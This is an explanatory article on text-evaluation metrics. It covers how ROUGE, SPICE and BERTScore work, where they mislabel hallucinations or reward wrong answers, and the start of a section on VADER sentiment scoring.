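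Max Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE and found that most omitted settings needed to reproduce their scores. It also found that thousands of papers had used nonstandard packages with errors that produce incorrect scores. Because authors rarely cite the software they used, readers usually cannot tell which published scores are affected.

### ROUGE as a label for right and wrong answers

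Researchers have also used ROUGE to decide whether answers are correct. A *hallucination* is a fluent but false statement by a language model, and a hallucination detector is meant to flag such statements, often by measuring how uncertain the model is. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. A common rule was to count an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L F1 against a reference answer was below 0.3. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) traces this rule to a 2023 study by Kuhn and colleagues.

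The rule fails any answer more than about 5.7 times as long as its reference. For an m-word reference and an n-word answer, F1 is at most 2m/(m + n), so an answer that long cannot reach 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with "1813" as the reference. A model answered that Jane Austen wrote it and that it was published in 1813. That answer has 12 words, one of which matches, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15, and the rule labels it a hallucination. In another example, the reference was "24 episodes" and the model answered "23 episodes". Half the words match, so the wrong answer scores 0.5 and passes.

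To see how often such errors occur, Janiak and colleagues had three people check 200 answers by Mistral 7B, a small open model, to questions from Google searches. They compared the human verdicts with labels from the ROUGE rule and from GPT-4o mini, used as an LLM judge. Each method flagged 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong. But 60% of the answers that ROUGE flagged were correct, compared with 26% for the judge. The researchers had selected answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE's error rate on ordinary answers is probably lower.

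They then tested six detectors on three question-answering datasets, using answers from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The scores below are AUROC values averaged over the three datasets. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The last row gives the score for treating longer answers as more suspicious.

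| Detector | What it measures | Llama: ROUGE labels | Llama: judge labels | Mistral: ROUGE labels | Mistral: judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its answer | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalized entropy | Uncertainty per token over several answers | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | How much several answers differ in meaning | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
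| Eigenscore | How much the model's internal states differ between answers | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | How many dimensions the internal states occupy | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | How spread out the internal states are | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Answer length | Number of tokens | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

All six detectors did worse on Mistral's answers when the judge supplied the labels. On Llama's answers, three did worse and three did slightly or moderately better. The largest fall on a single dataset was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to the Google questions, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides the difference by the lower score; relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing, which is perhaps the most useful comparison.

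The labels also changed which of the six detectors looked best. With ROUGE labels, eRank came first on Llama's answers and Eigenscore on Mistral's. Semantic entropy came first on both with the judge's labels, so a developer who relied on ROUGE would have chosen the wrong detector to improve.

### Answer length as a detector

With ROUGE labels, answer length alone beat all six detectors on both models. This result is largely circular, because the 0.3 rule labels long answers as wrong and length then predicts the label. Any detector that tracks length benefits in the same way. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

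Janiak and colleagues also lengthened Mistral's answers by repeating the sentences in them. On the Google questions, four repetitions raised AUROC with ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.964, so detection seemed to improve even though the answers contained no new claims.

Length remained a competitive detector with the judge's labels, beating three of the six methods on Llama's answers and four on Mistral's. With five examples of short answers in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers scored 0.713 for Mistral, second only to semantic entropy at 0.732. Wrong answers tended to be longer, so length did provide some information about correctness. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found the same pattern on another dataset, where one model's hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. However,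 the uncertainty measures in that study did not consistently depend on length, so a detector can use information other than length.

One way to check whether a detector relies on length is to match right and wrong answers by length before testing it. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) did this for four models on two datasets, and the AUROC of length fell to between 0.500 and 0.530. A detector that still does well on such data must be using something other than length.

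### Replacing the labels

Many newer studies use an LLM judge instead of ROUGE, but they still have to define what counts as a hallucination. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals to answer as hallucinations, while *CHORD* (2026), a study of a newer detector, groups them with correct answers. With example answers in the prompt, Llama refused 924 of 4,150 questions in one dataset, and the judge marked 18.3% of its answers as correct. Under *CHORD*'s rule, which adds the refusals, about 41% would count as free of hallucination.

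Judges' mistakes also depend on their instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared seven LLM judges and found that prompts about faithfulness to the reference often led them to reject true statements that a short reference did not mention. A prompt that distinguished missing information from contradictions greatly reduced this error for most judges. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that detectors built on language models look better than they are when language models also supply the labels.

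*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that labels based on ROUGE, BLEU and LLM judges disagree substantially, and that choosing among labelling methods can improve a favoured detector's rank. Researchers can do this unintentionally. Checking a sample of labels by hand and committing to a labelling method before comparing detectors would reduce this risk.

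### Short answers and copied text

ROUGE works better when correct answers are short and have a predictable form. Janiak and colleagues measured how well ROUGE separated answers that the judge marked right from those it marked wrong. Adding example answers to the prompt raised ROUGE's AUROC from 0.878 to 0.921 for Llama and from 0.825 to 0.878 for Mistral. ROUGE did better than BERTScore in all four cases. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so part of the trouble with the ROUGE labels probably came from applying a fixed cut-off of 0.3 to answers of very different lengths.

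Even then, ROUGE scores can make a change in format look like a change in accuracy. The examples mainly taught Mistral to answer briefly. Its accuracy on the Google questions rose from 7.8% to 20.9% under the 0.3 rule but fell slightly, from 39.0% to 35.8%, under the judge's labels.

Word overlap is also well suited to detecting copying, because copying is about wording. The suspected source serves as the reference, and precision is the appropriate score. If a model's output is 50 words copied from a 5,000-word article, precision is 1 but F1 is only 0.02, because the output contains so little of the article. Shared runs of four or more words are better evidence of copying than ROUGE-L, because writers seldom produce the same long phrases by chance. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, and a long article contains so many common words that much of an unrelated sentence can appear in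 it in the same order.

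## SPICE: overlap of objects, attributes and relations

SPICE breaks an output and a reference into small statements, such as "there is a girl" and "the girl is young", and measures how many they share. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) designed it for image captions because n-gram metrics reward shared phrasing even when two captions describe different things. For example, they compare "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" with "A giraffe standing on top of a green field". The ROUGE-L F1 is 0.63, although the pictures have almost nothing in common.

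### From a caption to a score

SPICE first runs a *dependency parser*, which links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. It then applies nine rules to turn the result into a *scene graph*, which records the objects a text mentions, their attributes and the relations between them. The rules come from a parser that Schuster, Krishna and colleagues (2015) built for image search and described in *Generating Semantically Precise Scene Graphs from Textual Descriptions for Improved Image Retrieval*.

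Each part of the graph becomes a *tuple*, a short list of one, two or three elements. The caption about the girl yields six:

- Objects: (girl), (court)
- Attributes: (girl, young), (girl, standing), (court, tennis)
- Relation: (girl, on top of, court)

Two tuples match if every element of one is the same word as its counterpart in the other, ignoring word endings, or a synonym of it in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. SPICE is the F1 of these matches, which works out as

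$$\text{SPICE} = \frac{2 \times \text{matching tuples}}{\text{tuples in the output} + \text{tuples in the reference}}$$

The table scores three captions against the one about the girl. We worked out their tuples by hand.

| Output | Tuples | Matches | SPICE | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a girl standing on top of a tennis court" | 5 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| "a young boy standing on top of a tennis court" | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
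| "a giraffe standing on top of a green field" | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |

Changing "girl" to "boy" means four of the six tuples no longer match, because SPICE gives no credit for a tuple with even one wrong element. Anderson and colleagues chose this rule because relations such as "in" and "on" are so common in captions that they arguably deserve no credit when they connect the wrong objects.

SPICE is less good at recognizing paraphrases. Anderson and colleagues use two captions of the same image, "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it", to show that n-gram metrics miss shared meaning. By a hand count, SPICE misses most of it too. WordNet treats "veggie" and "vegetable" as synonyms but not "pot" and "pan", so the captions share only one tuple out of six or seven each and score about 0.15.

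### Why more references lower the score

When there are several references, SPICE merges their scene graphs into one, so an output has to cover everything any writer mentioned for a perfect score. If the merged graph has 100 tuples and a caption has six, all of them correct, its score is 12/106, or 0.11.

SPICE scores tend to fall as references are added, whereas scores from BLEU and the usual version of ROUGE tend to rise. The developers' notes, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Semantic Propositional Image Caption Evaluation* page, give typical SPICE scores on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, of 0.15 to 0.20 with five references per image and 0.03 to 0.07 with 40. A SPICE score therefore means little unless we know how many references were used.

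### Agreement with people on captions

The main evidence for SPICE comes from a 2015 competition on COCO images. Anderson and colleagues compared metric scores with human judgements for 15 captioning systems and a set of human captions, using 40 references per image. The table gives system-level Pearson's r. METEOR is a translation metric that also matches synonyms, and CIDEr is a caption metric that gives rare n-grams more weight.

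| Metric | At least as good as a human caption | Correctness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.65 | −0.55 |
| CIDEr | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| METEOR | 0.53 | 0.86 | −0.10 |
| SPICE | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

SPICE correlates much better than the other metrics with human judgments of overall quality, and slightly better with judgments of correctness. Part of the large lead may come from a single data point, the human captions. People clearly preferred these to the captions of any system, and only SPICE ranked them first, while METEOR ranked them fourth and CIDEr seventh. With 16 data points, one that far from the rest can change Pearson's r considerably. But SPICE was also the only metric that identified the five best systems. The paper presents SPICE's correlation with detail as a distinctive strength, but its p-value of 0.07 is above the usual threshold for significance.

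SPICE matched human ratings of single captions only slightly better than CIDEr did. On a dataset of about 5,700 rated captions, its Kendall's τ with the ratings was 0.45, compared with 0.44 for CIDEr, 0.42 for METEOR and 0.32 for ROUGE-L. The τ between human raters was 0.73. On a second dataset, SPICE reached 0.39 and CIDEr 0.36.

In a third test, people chose which of two captions was more similar to a reference. With five references, SPICE matched their choice on 78.8% of pairs and METEOR on 80.8%. When models had written both captions, SPICE did slightly better than METEOR, at 68.2% against 66.8%. The test counted ties as correct, and SPICE probably produces more ties than METEOR because it compares a few tuples rather than words.

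All these ratings are of captions from 2016 or earlier. They show that SPICE could rank the systems of that period, but a metric's agreement with human ratings can change as captioning systems change.

Because SPICE is built from tuples, researchers can also score one kind of content at a time, as Anderson and colleagues did for colours and numbers. The best system scored 0.063 on colours, higher than the human captions (0.055), but no system scored above 0.033 on numbers, where the human captions scored 0.095. A single overlap score would not have shown that the systems were good at naming colours but poor at counting.

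### Fluency, repetition and parser errors

SPICE ignores fluency by design. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes well-formed captions and suggest adding a separate fluency measure where that assumption fails. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a study of generated traffic descriptions, also notes that SPICE, like n-gram metrics, overlooks fluency.

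SPICE also does not penalize repetition, because it counts each different tuple only once. For example, "a young girl and a young girl and a young girl" gets the same tuples as "a young girl". According to the notes on Ecosyste.ms, this led to ungrammatical captions when *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) trained captioning models on SPICE scores alone. Training on SPIDEr, a combination of SPICE and CIDEr, gave captions that human raters preferred.

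Other errors come from the parser. The 2018 survey *Video Description* gives the example "white dog swimming through river", where a parser might take "swimming" as the object and "dog" as its attribute. By a hand count, a caption misread this way would share only the tuple (river) with a correctly parsed copy of itself and would score about 0.2 instead of 1.

Schuster and colleagues measured how much such errors affect image search. Searches using graphs from their parsers placed the right images in the first ten results 27.1% of the time, compared with 33.4% for graphs made by people. This is a drop of nearly a fifth, even on the short descriptions for which the parsers were built. Schuster and colleagues nevertheless describe the parsers' graphs as almost as effective.

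### CommonGen and other everyday sentences

CommonGen, the task of writing an everyday sentence that contains a few given words, extended the use of SPICE beyond captions. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2019) argued in *CommonGen* that caption metrics suit this task because they focus on how the things mentioned are related.

To check the metrics against human judgment, five graduate students compared sentences by six models for plausibility. Each model's rank depended on how often its sentence came first, weighted by how many of the given words it used. Spearman's ρ with this ranking was 0.94 for SPICE, 0.91 for CIDEr, 0.88 for METEOR and ROUGE-2, and 0.78 for BLEU with n up to 4.

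Later papers cite this as evidence that SPICE agrees best with people on CommonGen, but six models are too few to establish which metric is best. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six lowers ρ from 1 to 0.94, and a second such swap lowers it to 0.89. The order of the metrics also depends on whether we multiply each model's published share of first places by its published word coverage. With this weighting, METEOR and ROUGE-2 reach 0.94 and SPICE 0.89. Without it, SPICE leads again, with 0.83 against 0.77. All three metrics ranked these models reasonably well.

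Even if SPICE had clearly won, it would have done so on a task close to captioning. Lin and colleagues drew the sets of words from collections of image and video captions and asked for one simple sentence about a common scene. The reference sentences in the test set average 13 words. The model and the human writers must all use the same given words, so many of the objects match regardless of how the sentences relate them.

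Captions also help models do the task. In *Retrieve, Caption, Generate*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2021) searched the web for images matching each set of words, captioned them automatically and gave the captions to the model as extra input. The SPICE score of one model, BART-large, rose from 31.9 to 34.6 out of 100, and human annotators preferred the new sentences on average.

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2024), in *Improving Diversity of Commonsense Generation by Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, extended the use of SPICE to explanations of why a statement makes no sense. They also used it on CommonGen, where a fine-tuned model and a prompted one had almost the same SPICE scores (30.3 and 30.1) but different BLEU scores (32.1 and 40.9). Without human ratings of the same sentences, we cannot tell which metric to trust.

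### Negation and argument

ReviewBench applies SPICE to peer reviews, which consist mainly of claims, reasons and objections. The scene-graph rules cover few of these. The rules that Schuster and colleagues list handle adjectives before nouns, subjects with their verbs and objects, sentences with "is", prepositional phrases, possessives, passives and clauses that modify nouns. Their list omits negation, conditions ("if the baselines were fair") and reasons ("because the sample is small").

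Consider "the experiments do not support the main claim". The following is an analysis by hand from the published rules, not output from the software. The sentence should yield four tuples:

- (experiment)
- (claim)
- (claim, main)
- (experiment, support, claim)

None of the rules covers "not", so "the experiments support the main claim" yields the same four tuples, and the two opposite verdicts get a SPICE score of 1. The software might handle negation in a way the paper does not describe, but even if it skipped the negated verb, the three remaining tuples would all match and the score would be 0.86.

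The same thing happens with the three sentences. R, "the plan is good and the costs are low", gives (plan), (plan, good), (cost) and (cost, low). By the published rules, the contradiction B gives the same tuples, so it scores 1, higher than its ROUGE-L of 0.95. The paraphrase A is about a proposal that works and is cheap, but WordNet does not list "proposal" as a synonym of "plan", so A shares no tuple with R and scores 0. On this example, SPICE is further from a reader's judgement than plain word counting.

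A low score is just as hard to interpret. A second reviewer might write "the evidence is too weak for such a bold conclusion", which makes nearly the same criticism as the sentence about the experiments. But its tuples concern evidence and a conclusion and match none of the other sentence's tuples, so the score is 0. A review that discusses only the paper's grammar would also score 0, and a long sentence that the parser misread might too. We cannot tell from the score alone whether the cause is different wording, a different opinion or a parsing error.

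Two texts can also score above 0 because they share a topic. In the 2015 competition, the human captions scored 0.190 on objects but only 0.054 on attributes and 0.023 on relations, so even captions of the same picture agree mostly on objects. Two reviews of the same paper will both mention its experiments, model and baselines. Each shared noun adds a matching tuple, whether the reviewers praise the experiments or reject them.

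Length is also a problem. The Stanford NLP Group's *Stanford Scene Graph Parser* page describes the parser's input as a single-sentence image description. Schuster and colleagues' method for working out what a pronoun refers to was right 88.5% of the time on 200 image descriptions, but it looks only within the sentence. If a review says "The ablation study is thin. It omits the largest model", the method cannot connect "It" to the study.

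*DiscoSG* (2025) introduced a dataset for training parsers to connect information across sentences. It contains image descriptions several sentences long, with 400 scene graphs annotated by hand and 8,430 synthetic ones. This training could help parsers handle pronouns, but the texts still describe pictures, and the graphs still contain only objects, attributes and relations.

We found no study that compares SPICE with human judgement on reviews, essays or other long argumentative text. A basic check would be to have people mark which criticisms two reviews share, then test whether pairs with more shared criticisms get higher SPICE scores. It should include pairs that discuss the same part of a paper but reach opposite verdicts, because SPICE seems most likely to fail on those.

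## BERTScore: matching words by their embeddings

BERTScore compares an output with a reference word by word, much as ROUGE-1 does, but it gives partial credit for words that are similar but not identical. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the need for this with the reference "people like foreign cars". The sentence "consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same thing, but its ROUGE-L F1 is only 0.25. "People like visiting places abroad" gets 0.44 because it begins with the same two words as the reference. BLEU and METEOR also wrongly rank the second sentence above the first.

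### From embeddings to F1

The calculation starts with a language model such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa, which learned by predicting hidden words in large amounts of text. The model turns each token of both texts into an embedding. These embeddings are *contextual*, meaning they depend on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets a different embedding in "river bank" than in "bank loan".

BERTScore then computes the cosine similarity between every output token and every reference token. With invented numbers for two output tokens and three reference tokens, the result might look like this:

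| | Reference token 1 | Reference token 2 | Reference token 3 | Best in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output token 1** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Output token 2** | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Best in column** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | |

Precision is the average of the best match in each row, (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. Recall is the average of the best match in each column, (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5)/3 = 0.73. Their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.79. For a reference with tokens x and an output with tokens y,

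$$P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\,\cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,\cos(x_i, y_j)$$

If the cosine were 1 for identical words and 0 for all others, these formulas would give ordinary word precision and recall, except that a repeated word would count every time.

This is called *greedy matching*. Each token is paired with its best match, even if another token has the same one. In the table, output token 2 is the best match for both reference tokens 2 and 3. An alternative method finds the best overall assignment instead. Zhang and colleagues report that BERTScore did at least as well as this method after they added the method's other improvements to BERTScore.

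An optional weighting gives rare tokens more influence. A token's weight is −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it, so a token in one sentence out of 100 gets a weight of 4.6 and a token in 90 of them gets 0.1. If reference token 3 had four times the weight of each of the other two, recall in the table would fall from 0.73 to 0.62. In the paper's translation tests, this weighting helped a little in some cases but not in others.

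When there are several references, BERTScore usually scores the output against each one and keeps the highest result, as ROUGE often does. Kang and colleagues apply the same calculation to pairs of outputs from one model and treat a low score as a sign of diversity.

BERTScore needs more computing power than word counting, but not much more. Zhang and colleagues scored 2,998 translated sentences in 15.6 seconds with BERTScore on one consumer graphics card, compared with 5.4 seconds for BLEU.

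### Why raw scores bunch near the top

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, but raw BERTScores usually fall in a narrow band. According to the developers' changelog on PyUp, good and bad examples get very similar scores with RoBERTa, though the metric still ranks them correctly.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the geometry of the embeddings is the cause. If a model's embeddings all point in roughly similar directions, even unrelated tokens have a fairly high cosine similarity.

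Greedy matching raises the scores further because it keeps only the best match for each token. Suppose the cosines between unrelated tokens are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A token's best match then averages 0.65 among 10 unrelated tokens and 0.75 among 100.

To make the scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues introduced *baseline rescaling*. They paired up random sentences from a large collection of web pages, a million pairs for each language and model, and took the average BERTScore of these pairs as a baseline, b. A raw score x then becomes

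$$\frac{x-b}{1-b}$$

A rescaled score of 0 means that two texts match no better than random sentences do on average, and 1 means a perfect match. With a b of 0.83, a realistic value for RoBERTa, raw scores of 0.85 and 0.91 become 0.12 and 0.47. PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the download page for the developers' software, gives an example with a raw F1 of 0.959 and a rescaled F1 of 0.759, which implies a b of about 0.83.

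Rescaling never changes a ranking if all the scores use the same b. It divides every difference by 1 − b, here 0.17, so a gap of 0.06 becomes 0.35. But it increases random errors by the same factor, so the metric separates good outputs from bad ones no better than before, and its correlation with human ratings stays the same.

The baseline also comes from single sentences. Each token in a longer text has more candidates to match, so two unrelated essays would probably score above 0 after rescaling.

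### Which scores can be compared

A BERTScore of 0.85 means little unless we know how the researchers computed it. Rescaling alone can lower a score from 0.96 to 0.76, as in the PyPI example.

The choice of model also affects the score. According to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and evaluation tools, the default for English is RoBERTa-large, but one of its examples uses a smaller BERT model. In notes reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the developers recommend DeBERTa models for closer agreement with human ratings.

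Even with the same model, the score depends on which *layer* the embeddings come from. RoBERTa-large processes text in 24 steps, or layers, and each produces an embedding for every token. For each model, Zhang and colleagues picked the layer that worked best on translations from 2016. The software uses layer 17 for RoBERTa-large.

Rescaling sets random pairs to 0 and identical texts to 1, but two models can still give different scores to the pairs in between, so their scores are not comparable. The software therefore prints a code with each result that records the model, layer, weighting, software version and any rescaling. When papers include this code, readers can check whether two scores are on the same scale.

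### What BERTScore does better than ROUGE

BERTScore can recognize a paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. In sentence A, for example, it can match "cheap" with R's "costs" and "low", and "proposal" with "plan".

Much of the original evidence for BERTScore comes from a 2018 translation competition. For individual sentences translated into English from seven languages, its Kendall's τ with human judgements ranged from 0.26 to 0.55 depending on the language. BLEU's was lower for every language, ranging from 0.15 to 0.42.

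BERTScore's advantage over BLEU was smaller for whole systems, where BLEU's correlation with human scores was already above 0.95 for six of the seven languages. For the seventh, Turkish, BERTScore's correlation was 0.50, compared with 0.66 for BLEU, but there were only five Turkish systems. When Zhang and colleagues created 10,000 artificial systems by mixing sentences from the real ones, BERTScore's correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.59 for BLEU.

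The results for image captions depend heavily on which variant of BERTScore we use. The table gives Pearson's r between each metric and the share of captions that people considered at least as good as a human caption, calculated across 12 captioning systems.

| Metric | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BERTScore recall, rare tokens weighted more | 0.92 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.89 |
| SPICE | 0.76 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.32 |
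| ROUGE-L | 0.09 |
| BERTScore precision | −0.11 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERTScore surpasses SPICE on captions. The recall version does, but F1, which they recommend for translation, did much worse than SPICE. Perhaps people preferred captions that mentioned more of what was in the picture, which recall rewards and precision does not.

Zhang and colleagues also tested sentences with swapped words. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but mean different things. On pairs of questions that included such swaps, BERTScore's F1 was higher for a true paraphrase than for a false one 68.5% of the time. The figure for ROUGE-L was 53.6%, little better than guessing. Contextual embeddings probably explain the difference, because a word's embedding can change when the word moves to another place in the sentence.

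Still, BERTScore got almost a third of these comparisons wrong. A BERT model trained on similar pairs reached 83.1%. BERT can therefore learn to use more information about word order than greedy matching gets from its embeddings.

BERTScore has also done well in more recent tests on translation, coming third at the item level in the WMT25 evaluation. Translation suits the metric because every good translation of a sentence must say the same thing, so outputs differ mainly in wording and in fairly small errors. Open-ended answers, by contrast, can make different claims in much the same vocabulary.

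### Wrong research topics with high scores

*BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems can identify research directions that were obscure between 2019 and 2023 but later became important. The researchers collected 66 such directions, covering 25 established topics in AI, as references. Seven systems then listed their own predictions, and the researchers checked which ones named the same direction as a reference.

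For the topic of large language models, they also found the GPT-5.4 prediction with the highest BERTScore for each reference. The table shows some of these, and two correct predictions that scored lower than a wrong one. Scores are out of 100.

| Prediction | Reference | Same direction? | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter-efficient finetuning | Parameter-efficient tuning | Yes | 92.0 |
| Interpretability and mechanistic understanding deficits | Long-context understanding in large language models | No | 91.2 |
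| Long-context dependence and context window limitations | Long-context understanding in large language models | Yes | 90.1 |
| Program-aided and code-interpreted reasoning | Retrieval-augmented language models | No | 89.8 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Retrieval-augmented language models | Yes | 89.6 |
| Scaling-law-guided model development | LLM-based automated program repair | No | 86.7 |

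The six wrong predictions that Zhou and colleagues list scored between 86.7 and 91.2. Rescaling would not help. With b = 0.83, the scores of 91.2 and 90.1 for the long-context reference become 0.48 and 0.42, and the wrong prediction still scores higher.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the shared vocabulary of the field. The phrases are short and use the same few words, such as "learning", "model", "language" and "training", and RoBERTa gives technical terms from one field similar embeddings, so nearly every token has a good match. The word that identifies the topic, such as "retrieval", may match poorly, but it is only one of several in the average. Even unrelated phrases from the field score above 0.85 without rescaling.

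Zhou and colleagues chose these examples from one model and one topic to illustrate the problem, so the examples do not show how often a wrong prediction scores higher than a correct one. The results for whole systems are more informative. BERTScore, computed on each system's complete lists, ranged only from 80.8 to 83.3, while an LLM judge's F1, which counted only predictions about the same specific direction, ranged from 4.4 to 10.1.

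The rankings were also unrelated, with a Spearman's ρ of −0.07 by our calculation. The judge ranked DeepSeek-R1 first and Qwen3-8B last, while BERTScore ranked them fourth and second. Two human annotators agreed with the judge about which systems were best and worst. Seven systems are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but BERTScore would have misled anyone who used it to choose among them.

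A prediction can be plausible even if it matches no reference. Two annotators looked at 100 such predictions, and one considered 57% of them plausible and the other 49%. But a reference-based metric is supposed to measure whether the output agrees with the reference, and these predictions did not.

### Why one "not" barely lowers the score

BERTScore also handles negation poorly, because it averages over many tokens and a single important one has little effect on the score. Sentence B, which only adds "not" to R, is an example.

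Suppose, with invented numbers, that "good" in R matches "good" in B at only 0.8 because "not" has changed its context. The other eight words match their copies at 0.98, and "not" matches its closest word at 0.5. Precision is then 0.91, recall is 0.96 and F1 is 0.94. The paraphrase A would score as high only if the best matches between its tokens and R's averaged about 0.94.

As with ROUGE, the effect nearly disappears in a longer text. In a 100-word text, the same two poor matches lower the score by less than 0.01. Giving rare tokens more weight could shrink the effect further, since "not" is a common word.

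Replacing a word with its opposite may not lower BERTScore much. BERT learned its embeddings by predicting hidden words, and both "good" and "bad" could complete "the plan is ...". Words that fit the same gaps tend to get similar embeddings, even when they are opposites.

Published scores for a single pair like R and B are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026), which had language models write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, studies that combine the results of earlier ones. In one condition, the models received the title of the meta-analysis and the abstracts of the studies it covered. In the second, the researchers first reversed the factual claims in every abstract. In the third, the models received only the title and had to rely on what they had learned in training.

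A panel of three LLM judges compared each conclusion with the published one and scored it from 0 to 5. The table gives the lowest and highest average across seven model configurations.

| What the models received | LLM judges, out of 5 | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Title only | 1.77–2.90 | 0.830–0.850 |
| Title and real abstracts | 2.55–3.16 | 0.835–0.855 |
| Title and reversed abstracts | 0.98–1.19 | 0.840–0.845 |

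The models generally accepted the reversed claims and wrote false conclusions. The judges' scores fell by more than half for every model, but BERTScore barely changed. It was slightly higher with the reversed abstracts for five of the seven configurations, although all these differences could be due to chance. A false conclusion about a drug names the same drug, disease and outcome as a true one, so most of its tokens still match.

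This test is less controlled than adding "not" to a sentence, because the models wrote new text each time and could have changed more than the direction of the claims. The judges are also only a substitute for human experts. Their scores had correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 with those of nine people with medical or biological training, but that check did not include conclusions from reversed abstracts. Even so, a metric that gives true and false medical conclusions the same score is a poor measure of agreement.

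### Exam answers in Greek

High scores for wrong answers would matter less if BERTScore still ranked models correctly. In *Pass or Fail?*, Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026) tested its rankings on open-ended questions from two Greek entrance exams, Prot-Ex for selective state schools and Pan-Ex for universities. They scored four models' answers with BERTScore and with an LLM judge, Gemma 3 27B, which compared each answer with an official or published solution.

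In one maths question, two children have 27 sweets between them. After one gives some to the other, they have 15 and 12, and the task is to find how many each had at the start. The right answer is 21 and 6, but Llama 3.1 8B answered 15 and 12. The judge gave this answer 0, while BERTScore gave it 0.71. The reference solution includes both 15 and 12 in its working, so the numbers in the wrong answer had exact matches.

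The table gives average scores on the open-ended questions as percentages. The last column shows accuracy on Pan-Ex's multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which a program can mark without a judge.

| Model | Prot-Ex: BERTScore | Prot-Ex: judge | Pan-Ex: BERTScore | Pan-Ex: judge | Pan-Ex: closed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 71.3 | 84.2 | 63.9 | 75.5 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 69.4 | 83.5 | 66.9 | 74.0 | 72.5 |
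| KriKri 8B | 68.3 | 69.9 | 64.8 | 59.3 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 45.5 | 65.7 | 30.8 | 49.5 |

BERTScore's averages lie between 64% and 71%, while the judge's range from 31% to 84%. (The Greek averages are lower than those in *MedMeta*, but this does not mean that the answers were worse, since Greek text usually requires a different underlying model.)

A metric with a narrow range can still be useful. BERTScore ranked the four models in the same order as the judge on Prot-Ex, but on Pan-Ex it ranked the judge's best model last and the judge's worst model second.

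The judge made mistakes too. It gave a quarter of the marks to an answer about Ancient Greek grammar that was simply wrong, and it belongs to the same family as one of the models it marked. But the results on the closed questions support its main findings on Pan-Ex, because the two larger models also scored well ahead there and Llama came last.

The judge and BERTScore disagreed especially strongly in Latin. Qwen3 had the highest average score from the judge, at 66%, but the lowest BERTScore, at 53%. Llama had 33% from the judge but a BERTScore of 62%. Answer length could be part of the reason, since a correct explanation still lowers precision if the reference does not include one.

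## VADER and sentiment consistency

VADER (Valence Aware Dictionary and sEntiment Reasoner) measures how positive or negative a text sounds by adding up ratings of its words. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) designed it for social media posts.

### From word ratings to a compound score

Ten crowdworkers rated each of about 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive), without seeing it in a sentence. Hutto and Gilbert kept just over 7,500, dropping those with an average rating of zero and those whose ratings varied widely. "Okay" has a rating of 0.9, "good" 1.9 and "great" 3.1, while "bad" and "horrible" are both rated −2.5.

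VADER adds up the ratings in a text, adjusts them by a few rules, and converts the sum s into a *compound score* between −1 and 1:

$$\text{compound} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+15}}$$

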